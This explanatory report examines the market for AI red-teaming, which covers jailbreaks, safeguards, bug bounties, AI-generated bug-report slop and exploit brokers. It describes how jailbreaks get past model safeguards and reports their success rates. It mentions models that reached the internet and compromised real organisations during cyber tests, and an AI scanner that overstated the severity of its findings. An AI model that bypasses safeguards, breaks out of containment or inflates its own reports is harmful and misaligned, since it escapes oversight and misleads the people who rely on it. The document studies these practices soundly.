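# Incentives for hype and disclosure in the commercial AI red-teaming market

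## What is bought and sold when outsiders test an AI model?

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it, either with its owner's consent or in the public interest. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Labs, the companies that develop and serve AI models, attack their own products this way and also pay outsiders to do it. The outsiders sell evidence, which can be a demonstration that a model will do something its lab meant to prevent or a record of serious attempts that failed. Venture-backed firms, charities, contest platforms and hobbyists all supply this evidence, and some of them depend on attention as much as on fees.

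### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A lab's safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop misuse of a model. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests. The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests or answers they flag as harmful. Access rules limit who may use the riskiest versions, and monitoring detects patterns of abuse afterwards. Labs combine these safeguards because none of them stops all misuse.

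Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. The margin annoys legitimate users, but it also means that an attacker can get past a classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website and, because of allergies, forbids it to discuss any recipe with nuts. A narrow jailbreak might be an odd phrasing that gets the chatbot to give the walnut cake recipe but no other forbidden recipe. A universal jailbreak might be a paragraph that, placed before any question, gets the chatbot to discuss everything on the forbidden list. If the bakery had also blocked coconut as a precaution, Anthropic would call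 a jailbreak that only got the chatbot to discuss coconut minor, because it stays within the safety margin.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even on unrelated subjects. Its example is an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on almost any banned topic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards by the non-profit FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks. A technique that works only on cyber requests can therefore qualify. Readers told that a model has suffered "a universal jailbreak" need to know which definition is being used.

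### Who pays, and in what coin

Labs are the most prominent buyers, and much of their money goes to a few commercial firms. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular to work out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Irregular has annual revenue in the millions of dollars and has raised $80 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m*. The gap suggests that its investors expect a far larger market than today's handful of labs. Scale AI, better known for preparing training data, also offers red-teaming.

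Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, has the most varied business of this kind. It runs public contests on its Arena platform, where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the autumn 2026 contest, with Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI as sponsors. The company also runs private arenas for labs, sometimes on models without guardrails. Participants in the private arenas sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal what they find. A third line of business serves companies that deploy AI models in their own products. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* offers them private attacks by people picked from the best Arena performers.

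Gray Swan earns reputation as well as fees from testing labs' models. Labs publish a system card (or model card) with each major model, describing the tests it went through, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises them "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan then uses the citations to sell its services. Its *Securing AI Takes an Ecosystem* tells prospective partners that the company appears in every major lab's system cards and that "that credibility becomes yours". Wing Venture Capital, which co-led the $40 million funding round that Link (2026) announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, makes a similar point to investors. Its *Investing in Gray Swan* describes the relationship with the labs as "a wedge into the enterprise", meaning banks, healthcare systems and other firms that now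 need similar tests. A lab contract can therefore be worth much more to Gray Swan than its fee, and so would be more costly to lose.

Non-profit testers try to limit that dependence. FAR.AI is funded mainly by philanthropy, including the funding announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. It charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that donors do not subsidise them, but its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps income from them at 10% of annual revenue. The same policy lets FAR.AI sign NDAs about unreleased models, but never about models already open to the public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models for dangerous abilities, goes further and takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept extensive free access to their models, which is a kind of subsidy that a lab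 could withdraw.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Bounty platforms act as middlemen, charging companies to host the offer and handle the reports, while the people who find the flaws collect the rewards. Anthropic uses one such platform, HackerOne, to take reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Parsons (2026), writing for another platform, Intigriti, in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, expects the testing of safeguards to matter more to bounty programmes, an outcome in which Intigriti has a commercial interest. OpenAI's security programme now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

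Some outside testers are individuals. The best performer at getting models to break their rules on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's chat community grew to about 15,000 people, but Kahn quotes Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, as saying that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Contestants who do well may be invited to work on client engagements. Other testers work in public under a pseudonym. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, who announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 on X shortly after the model's release, as SecurityWeek reported. Such an announcement attracts followers and may later bring in money.

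Governments both buy tests and carry them out. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models before release, and both joined Gray Swan and several labs in the research behind CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The European Commission has engaged three non-profits, FAR.AI, SaferAI and SecureBio, to assess whether AI models could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*. A single defence can involve most of these suppliers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for operational support and UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

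### Why the product is hard to judge

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons", so they offer an average price and owners of good cars stop selling. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems in a simulated market, where some poor systems have high accuracy scores that their sellers have a strong incentive to publish. Extending it to AI testing is only an analogy, but a close one. A list of jailbreaks shows that the testers found something, but a clean report could mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the testers were weak, and readers cannot tell which from the report alone.

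FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison shows how much a test's results depend on the tester. Timm and colleagues assembled a pool of known techniques and combined them first at random, then by expert choice. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks by FAR.AI's measure, compared with 385 of 500 expert combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. On both models, the expert combinations succeeded at least twelve times as often, though they drew on the same techniques. Neither method found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues note that this does not guarantee security, since they left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

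Hours worked are a poorer measure of red-teaming quality than the testers' skill. CNAS cites a January 2026 result in which Anthropic's classifiers withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The next month UK AISI published a stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The models and their defences differed, so the second result does not refute the first, but it does show that a buyer can infer little from total hours about what the next skilled attacker will achieve.

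Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a survey of outside assessment, that test periods rarely exceed a few weeks and are often only days, and that what testers find is only a lower bound on what could go wrong. Labs and testers nearly always negotiate confidential, one-off contracts that determine, among other things, what the tester may publish. Some system cards do not name the tester. By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now got days where they used to get weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed this to labs granting access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side."

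Brundage and colleagues warn that testing can decline into rubber-stamping when the company under test chooses and funds its tester, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They mention that insurers or regulators could pay instead, but recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Buyers also have few public prices to guide them. Only one of six commercial red-teaming products in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) had public prices. Promptfoo, a popular open-source testing tool in the same list, now belongs to OpenAI.

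Even expert buyers miss faults in testing. In August 2026 it emerged that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular. The labs, some of the best-informed customers in the world, had not caught the problem beforehand and blamed a misconfiguration. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular had in effect left a connection open, and that in one scenario its fictional target company had the domain name of a real website. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The fault was in containment and does not show that Irregular's findings were wrong.

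The public sees even less. Convincing proof that a model will help with a weapon has to include the help itself, so FAR.AI published shortened transcripts and gave the full ones only to the labs concerned. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots and found that organisers had shared specific examples of harmful output from only three. In some cases the organisers said the findings were too sensitive to publish, which may well have been true, but outsiders could not check. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety verges on "security theater".

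### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Most of this market's customs come from software security, and they fit AI models imperfectly. The right input triggers a typical software bug every time. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an honest description of a jailbreak gives its attack success rate, the share of attempts that the tester counts as getting past the safeguards. A screenshot of one success doesn't show whether the technique works nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

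Repairing a model also differs from repairing software. A software vendor can often remove a bug completely by correcting the code. A model learns what to refuse from examples, and CNAS points out that a boundary learned this way is always approximate and leaves something to exploit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an older study that patches for machine-learning flaws often close the hole only partly and can make the system perform worse. For example, after an outside report on Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

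A lab that runs a model on its own servers can fix flaws faster than an ordinary software vendor, because it can change the safeguards for everyone at once instead of waiting for customers to install a patch. This does not hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The lab's ability to change a model at any time also means that findings can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues list models that changed in the middle of an evaluation and providers that switched to weaker versions under heavy load without notice. If a jailbreak fails the day after it was found, the original finding may have been wrong, or the lab may have fixed the flaw overnight.

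The last difference is in how severity is judged. A bug that lets an intruder into a bank's computers is serious whatever other tools the intruder has, but the severity of a jailbreak depends on its capability gain, meaning how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been very serious. The same output today would add nothing to an attacker's capability, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak also adds little danger if it only gets a closed model to produce what an open-weight model already produces without one. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested a range of models for Scale AI with 1,849 cyber misuse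 prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%.

AI labs already offer bounties, but opinions differ on whether software security practices can be adapted to AI. *Position* (2024), a paper on disclosure in AI security, argues that adapting the existing processes is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were more hopeful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed bounties for getting past safeguards, but warned of the cost of triage (sorting incoming reports into valid, duplicate, minor and urgent) and asked how anyone should judge severity without knowing where a model is in use.

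### Hype on every side

Hype here means claiming more than the evidence shows. It need not involve lying, and a financial motive does not make a claim false. After Fable 5 came out, the bounty and testing firm 0DIN announced that 11 jailbreaks it already knew had worked on the model's first day, and promoted its own scanner in the same post. The count may be accurate, but readers can tell little about the danger until they know what each jailbreak unlocked. Fable 5 also looks fairly resistant next to the post's figures for two earlier Claude models, 130 working jailbreaks for one and 91 for the next. Pliny's announcement that the model was "liberated" raises the same difficulty, because useful answers on sensitive topics may or may not go beyond what a search engine provides.

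Labs can play up how dangerous their models are or oversell their defences. Playing up the danger advertises both the product and the lab's sense of responsibility. Fortune (2025), for example, covered a talk on Claude's victories in hacking contests under a headline about burnishing Anthropic's reputation for safety. On defences, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Such complaints show that a classifier blocks harmless requests, but they aren't evidence that it stops a determined attacker. The thousands of hours of outside and internal testing that Anthropic cites in the same statement are much better evidence of that.

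## What have software bug bounties shown about pay and the quality of reports?

Labs borrowed the bug bounty from the software industry, where Mozilla has paid outsiders for flaws in its products since 2004. Since then, a large company has roughly tripled its top rewards, and a well-known project has stopped paying altogether. Larger rewards have sometimes bought better findings. Bounties have also attracted reports that nobody checked before sending, and that problem became much worse once AI could write them.

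### From report to payment

A bounty starts with its scope, the list of products and kinds of attack that the company will pay for. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports that bug hunters saw scope as the biggest difference between programmes. A finder who believes they have a flaw within the scope writes a report, ideally with a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the company can run. During triage, reviewers check whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it, then rate its severity and set the payment.

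Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of them Google employees, describe the company's bug bounty program in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, which depend on the type of flaw and the sensitivity of the affected product. Its reviewers decide the actual sum, adding money for an excellent report and deducting it if, say, the attack works only in unusual conditions. Most reports turn out not to contain a bug.

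Reviewers therefore have considerable discretion, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, found preliminary evidence that they do not always use it objectively. It also cites research which found that open-source maintainers' decisions to accept a report depended on the report's quality and whether it included a proof of concept, not on formal criteria. A polished report thus helped a finder even before AI made polish easy to produce.

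### The finder's calculation

Suppose a finder is deciding whether to search a particular product for flaws. Let p be the chance of a valid find, d the chance that someone else reported it first, and B the reward. On average, hunting pays if

p × (1 − d) × B > C,

where C is the cost of the finder's time and tools. The term d matters because programmes normally pay only the first person to report a bug.

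In a hypothetical example, a finder has a 30% chance of finding a valid flaw worth $5,000, and a 40% chance that someone else has already reported it. The expected reward is 0.3 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $900. If the search takes 20 hours and the finder values an hour at $40, the cost is $800 and the search is just worthwhile. If more people join the programme and the chance of a duplicate rises to 50%, the expected reward falls to $750 and the finder would do better to look elsewhere.

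Duplicate reports rose disproportionately when the pandemic brought more finders into the bug bounty market, according to a study by Zrahia and colleagues that Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) cite in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*.

The B in the formula is also much smaller than the figure companies advertise. The security company Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a single flaw in 2025. According to its *bug bounties in the mythos era*, the company awarded $59,400 that year for just over 50 reports, and about 420 people took part. That comes to roughly $1,100 a report and $140 a participant. Some people who find serious flaws can earn more by selling them to exploit brokers, and many others are not motivated mainly by money. The economic model that Oyama and colleagues build on counts the reputation gained from a valid report as well as the bounty, so a programme can attract finders without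 paying them.

AI lowers C, the cost of producing a report. Suppose a finder can now have a plausible report written for $5, with a 1% chance that it is valid and a 50% chance that a valid report is a duplicate. At the same $5,000 bounty, the expected reward is $25, so it makes sense to send the report and a thousand more to other programmes. If a company spends $60 reviewing each report, it will spend $6,000 in staff time for every valid one, and half of the valid reports will be duplicates.

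The finder in this example has no reason to check the report first, because checking takes effort and the company bears the cost of a false alarm. Before AI-written submissions became a problem, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled the validation of bounty reports and the cost of processing them. The basic logic is that checking is worthwhile for the sender when (1 − p) × F exceeds v, where p is the chance that the report is valid, F is the penalty for an invalid report, and v is the cost of a check that would catch it. With no penalty, checking is never worthwhile. A $50 deposit, lost if the report is invalid, would turn the mass sender's expected gain of $20 a report, after the $5 cost, into a loss of about $30. It would cost the careful finder in the first example at most $35 a hunt on average, so that hunt would still be worthwhile.

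### What higher rewards buy

Early evidence on whether bounties are good value came from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of rewards for Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 in 501 rewards for Chrome flaws, and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190 rewards for Firefox flaws, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. The average reward was therefore about $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Yet the Chrome programme identified more than three times as many bugs, according to the study, as quoted in Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers*. The browsers differed in too many ways for this to show that smaller rewards work better, but Mozilla's higher average did not guarantee more bugs.

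Finifter and colleagues also compared bounties with salaries. Rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, about as much as employing one developer on a browser security team. According to Network Computing, they concluded that paying outsiders was between 2 and 100 times more cost-effective than hiring people to do the same work. The daily figures exclude the wages of the staff who read the reports, which matter far more when most reports are worthless.

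Adding finders helps, but with diminishing returns. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* and found that discoveries decline after a programme's launch. Finders take the easy bugs first. Each further bug is harder to find, and rewards seldom rise fast enough to make up for it, so finders have good reason to move to a newer programme. In the formula, p falls as a programme ages. A company may therefore have to pay more to keep people searching an old product.

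*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in reward. The study used more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual HackerOne programmes and statistical methods designed to separate the effect of pay from other differences between companies. The median elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring only 10–20% more valid reports, if the estimate held over so large a change. The study concluded that bounties suit companies of all sizes, but Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in showing that companies with modest budgets can run successful bounties.

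This seems to conflict with what bug hunters say. Of the 54 factors they listed for Akgul and colleagues, rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits. But money could matter a great deal to bug hunters and still have little effect on the number of reports if it mainly affects where the best of them look.

Google's experience suggests that higher pay brings in more valuable reports. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 957 bugs Google received before and after the change. Monthly bugs rose by about 37% in the programme with higher pay, though the researchers could not firmly attribute that overall increase to the money from their statistical tests. The increase in valuable bugs was clearer. Google received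 three more top-tier bugs a month, and bugs from reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.67. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards had stayed the same, saw no significant change.

The elasticity estimates differ just as sharply. Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.24 for bugs that Google rated high or critical in severity, which is not far from Sridhar and Ng's range. Their estimates are 1.34 for exceptional reports and 7.24 for top-tier bugs. These last two rest on a handful of bugs a month and are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for top-tier bugs runs from 2.2 to 32, so the conclusion that top-tier finds respond strongly to pay is safer than any particular number.

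After the rewards rose, about as many new finders joined each month as before, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced finders shifted their efforts towards the top tier. Wang and colleagues suggest that some finders are professionals who depend on the income and go where it is best, while others come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough payment to make writing it up worthwhile. Raising the top rewards therefore mostly affects the professionals, who are the people a company most wants to attract. The results date from 2024, before AI-written reports became common, so they are less affected by such reports but also a little dated.

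### Inflated severity and padded counts

Paying by severity gives finders a reason to argue for a higher rating on every flaw. Moving a flaw up one level may multiply the reward, and trying takes only a sentence or two. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer tool used on billions of devices, thinks finders almost never understate a problem.

Language models make it easier to inflate bug reports. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of how these models go wrong in security work, describes people using them to exaggerate minor issues and present old vulnerabilities as new. A model trained on a project's past code changes may even report a flaw as new when the developers fixed it years ago without announcing it. A reviewer who searches the public records will then find no match. The survey cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues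 in which readers preferred AI-generated explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong.

Bugs can be overrated even when no bounty is offered. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The project had asked for the scan and was paying no bounty. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". However, Anthropic had rated 44 of them as low severity, and curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

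Finders who gain from each accepted report also have a reason to send as many as possible. In March 2026, Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, announced permanent bans for submission farming, its term for sending masses of low-effort reports in the hope that some will pay. A high count can be valuable even when few of the reports earn money. In *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups*, a former security researcher examines the record of XBOW, a start-up that makes an AI tool for finding flaws. The tool had mostly flagged a single type of issue across many public targets. XBOW's own staff screened the results, and most of the programmes that received them paid nothing. The researcher concedes that this was probably an achievement, but says it was very different from what readers of the press coverage would have imagined.

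### The curl bounty and the flood of AI reports

curl began paying bounties in 2019, and for several years Stenberg considered the programme a success. By early July 2025 the project was receiving about two security reports a week. Around 20% of that year's submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The long-term rate of genuine reports had been about 15%. The maintainers tried new submission forms, detection of AI-written text and checks on the sender's reputation, but none of these helped enough, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts.

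At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports. It also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. The problem was the effort it took to disprove bad AI-assisted reports. Stenberg was not opposed to AI as such and knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

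Larger programmes had the same problem. Reports to Bugcrowd, whose customers include OpenAI, more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and most proved false, according to the Financial Times' *'Never-ending' AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes*. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes autonomous agents sending maintainers reports that lacked specific details. The file-sharing company Nextcloud suspended its payments but still credits people who report valid flaws. In August Apple limited how many open reports a finder may have, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. The volume of reports had hidden a macOS flaw worth $200,000, according to Leong (2026) in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*.

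In March, Google's open-source bug bounty programme began to demand stronger proof because many AI-generated reports contained invented explanations of how a flaw could be triggered or described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Google had still frozen the programme by October, according to Garland's *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (2026). In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The pause is temporary and applies to reports of product vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek.

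### Who pays for the filters

Most of the new rules change finders' incentives to submit reports. GitHub now requires a working demonstration, so each report takes more work. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward, so they can no longer make up for poor odds by submitting many reports. Cantina takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, but returns it after an honest mistake. The Node.js project, which makes software for running JavaScript on servers, went furthest and stopped accepting HackerOne reports from finders without a track record.

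These rules also burden good finders. Oyama and colleagues give the example of GitGuardian, a company that reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed its reports without payment because it could not prove that someone could exploit the keys without carrying out an attack itself. A rule against newcomers would have shut out some of the productive finders who joined Google's programme after it raised its rewards.

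Oyama and colleagues modeled whether the companies gain overall. In their model, skilled finders and criminals race to find the same severe bugs, and finders take part only if they expect to earn more than the rules cost them. Criminals never submit reports, so the rules do not slow them down. In the main scenario, stricter rules reduce the number of skilled finders from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs nothing, the company's total cost rises by about 9%, because criminals reach more of the bugs first. As reviewing becomes more expensive, the savings from fewer reports offset more of this loss, and beyond a certain point the rules save the company money.

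That point is higher for companies with more to lose from a breach, so strict rules are most likely to harm the companies that most need outside help. An AI lab worried about catastrophic misuse might well be in that position, though nobody has fitted the model to jailbreaks. At the values tested, a company that could adjust its bounty whenever the rules changed never gained from stricter ones, because it could reduce the number of participants by paying less instead. The results depend on assumptions about how many reports each hour of searching produces, which Oyama and colleagues could not measure directly.

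Companies can also change what they reward. In May 2026 Google restructured its Android and Chrome bounties to favour quality and real-world impact over volume, and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). This fits the evidence from 2024 that top rewards attract the best finders. However, the larger reward does little to discourage people from sending unchecked reports, because it makes even a report that is very unlikely to succeed worth sending. Other programmes have also turned to AI to read reports. The platform HackenProof now triages 70% of its submissions without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026).

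### When AI-assisted reports improved

When curl ended its bounty, it moved its security reports to GitHub. The project decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the level before AI. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI help. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Earlier that month he had given Michigan Public (2026) a lower estimate of about one vulnerability in ten reports, but said that most of the others described real bugs.

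curl continued to receive good reports. By May it was getting more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026). In April Stenberg expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81. A researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of the most serious, and the same service later sent the 45 overrated findings.

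Curl got better reports after it stopped paying for them, but AI models were improving at the same time, so the end of payment may not be the reason. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, said they were seeing the same trend. Still, removing the money may well have driven away the people who were sending slop, and Google was still complaining in October of invalid reports to its paid open-source programme. Curl's experience does show that a widely used project can attract plenty of valid reports without paying for them. That may not hold for a less famous project, and Stenberg had earlier acknowledged that lower rewards make a programme less attractive to some highly skilled professionals.

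A much larger study suggests that improvements in models are at least part of the explanation. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, most of which were not bounty submissions. They used language models to classify the reports and had people settle disagreements. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since people do not always disclose AI use. Among the AI-involved reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. Over the whole period, these reports were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter.

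The improvement is less certain than it sounds, because maintainers had not decided on about half of the AI-involved reports from 2026. They had confirmed a smaller share of reports when AI had discovered the bug by itself than when a person had run into it, and had left 62% of the reports of AI-discovered bugs undecided.

Using AI to reproduce the bug was associated with more than double the odds of a valid report, and using it to diagnose the cause was associated with about 40% higher odds. Using it to write the report made no detectable difference. AI-made demonstrations still need checking, since maintainers rejected 24% of those they assessed, compared with 5% of others. Liu and colleagues then followed their own advice and submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs with evidence that maintainers could verify. Maintainers accepted 70% of them, whereas 26% of reports in the whole dataset were valid.

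Valid reports still take work to handle, and open-source projects rely heavily on volunteers. At the end of March, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software. It said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js depended on the fund for its rewards and had to stop paying them. At curl, eleven of the bugs from the November scan were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

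## How do exploit brokers work, and could jailbreaks be traded the same way?

An exploit broker buys information about a security flaw from the person who found it and resells it, usually to a government that wants to break into phones or computers. The broker pays the finder to tell nobody else, whereas a bug bounty pays the finder to tell the company that can fix the flaw. The product is normally a zero-day exploit, which is working attack code for a flaw that has no public patch.

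Researchers can earn much more by secretly selling an exploit to a government than by reporting the flaw to a bounty programme. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) report that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for as much as $300,000. Bounty platforms paid an average of $300 to $650 per flaw. Governments pay more partly because they want code that works reliably on many versions of a product, whereas a bounty programme usually accepts a simple demonstration. In RAND's data, turning a known flaw into such code took a median of 22 days. Ablon and Bogart estimate the labour cost of an average exploit at about $30,000, not counting searches that found nothing.

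### Two attempts to sell a flaw

In 2005 Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a flaw in a common Linux program that an attacker could exploit remotely. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes his attempt to sell it. A dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified delayed any sale until July 2006. A friend's company then offered it to government agencies in return for 10% of the price. One agency offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. An official there had said he was not allowed to name a price, according to an interview that Soghoian (2012) quotes in a talk on exploit sales.

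The $80,000 deal required the exploit to work on a version of Linux where it did not yet work. Miller handed over the code for testing before receiving any money. After two weeks without a decision, he posted a hash of it on a public mailing list. The hash, a short string computed from the file, could later prove that he had the code at that time without revealing its contents. He then settled for $50,000, whether or not the exploit worked on the other version, and received a cheque soon afterwards.

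His second attempt failed. In early 2007 an acquaintance asked him to help sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Offers started at $5,000, and they agreed on $12,000 with a security company. They then learned that Microsoft had already released a patch, 24 days after the acquaintance found the flaw.

Both sales were difficult because a buyer cannot judge an exploit without seeing it work, but a demonstration, or even a detailed description, may reveal enough for the buyer to find the flaw without paying. Miller suggests that the two sides meet in person. The buyer would install the software on the seller's computer, and the seller would attack it over a direct cable and then take the computer home. In practice, the established buying programmes he describes asked to see the flaw before making an offer. If a buyer took the information and refused to pay, the finder could retaliate mainly by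 publishing the flaw, which would make it worthless to both of them.

### How the contract pays for silence

Buyers generally demand exclusivity, but the finder still knows the flaw after selling it. Miller notes that a contract can require the finder to return the money if they reveal the flaw. The buyer would still struggle to prove that the finder had sold it to someone else or reported it to the vendor under another name.

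Some sellers lease their exploits rather than sell them. Ablon and Bogart found that leases typically lasted about two years, were usually exclusive and often included an option to renew. A customer has little reason to renew once the software vendor has fixed the flaw, so the seller has a financial reason to keep the flaw secret for the whole term.

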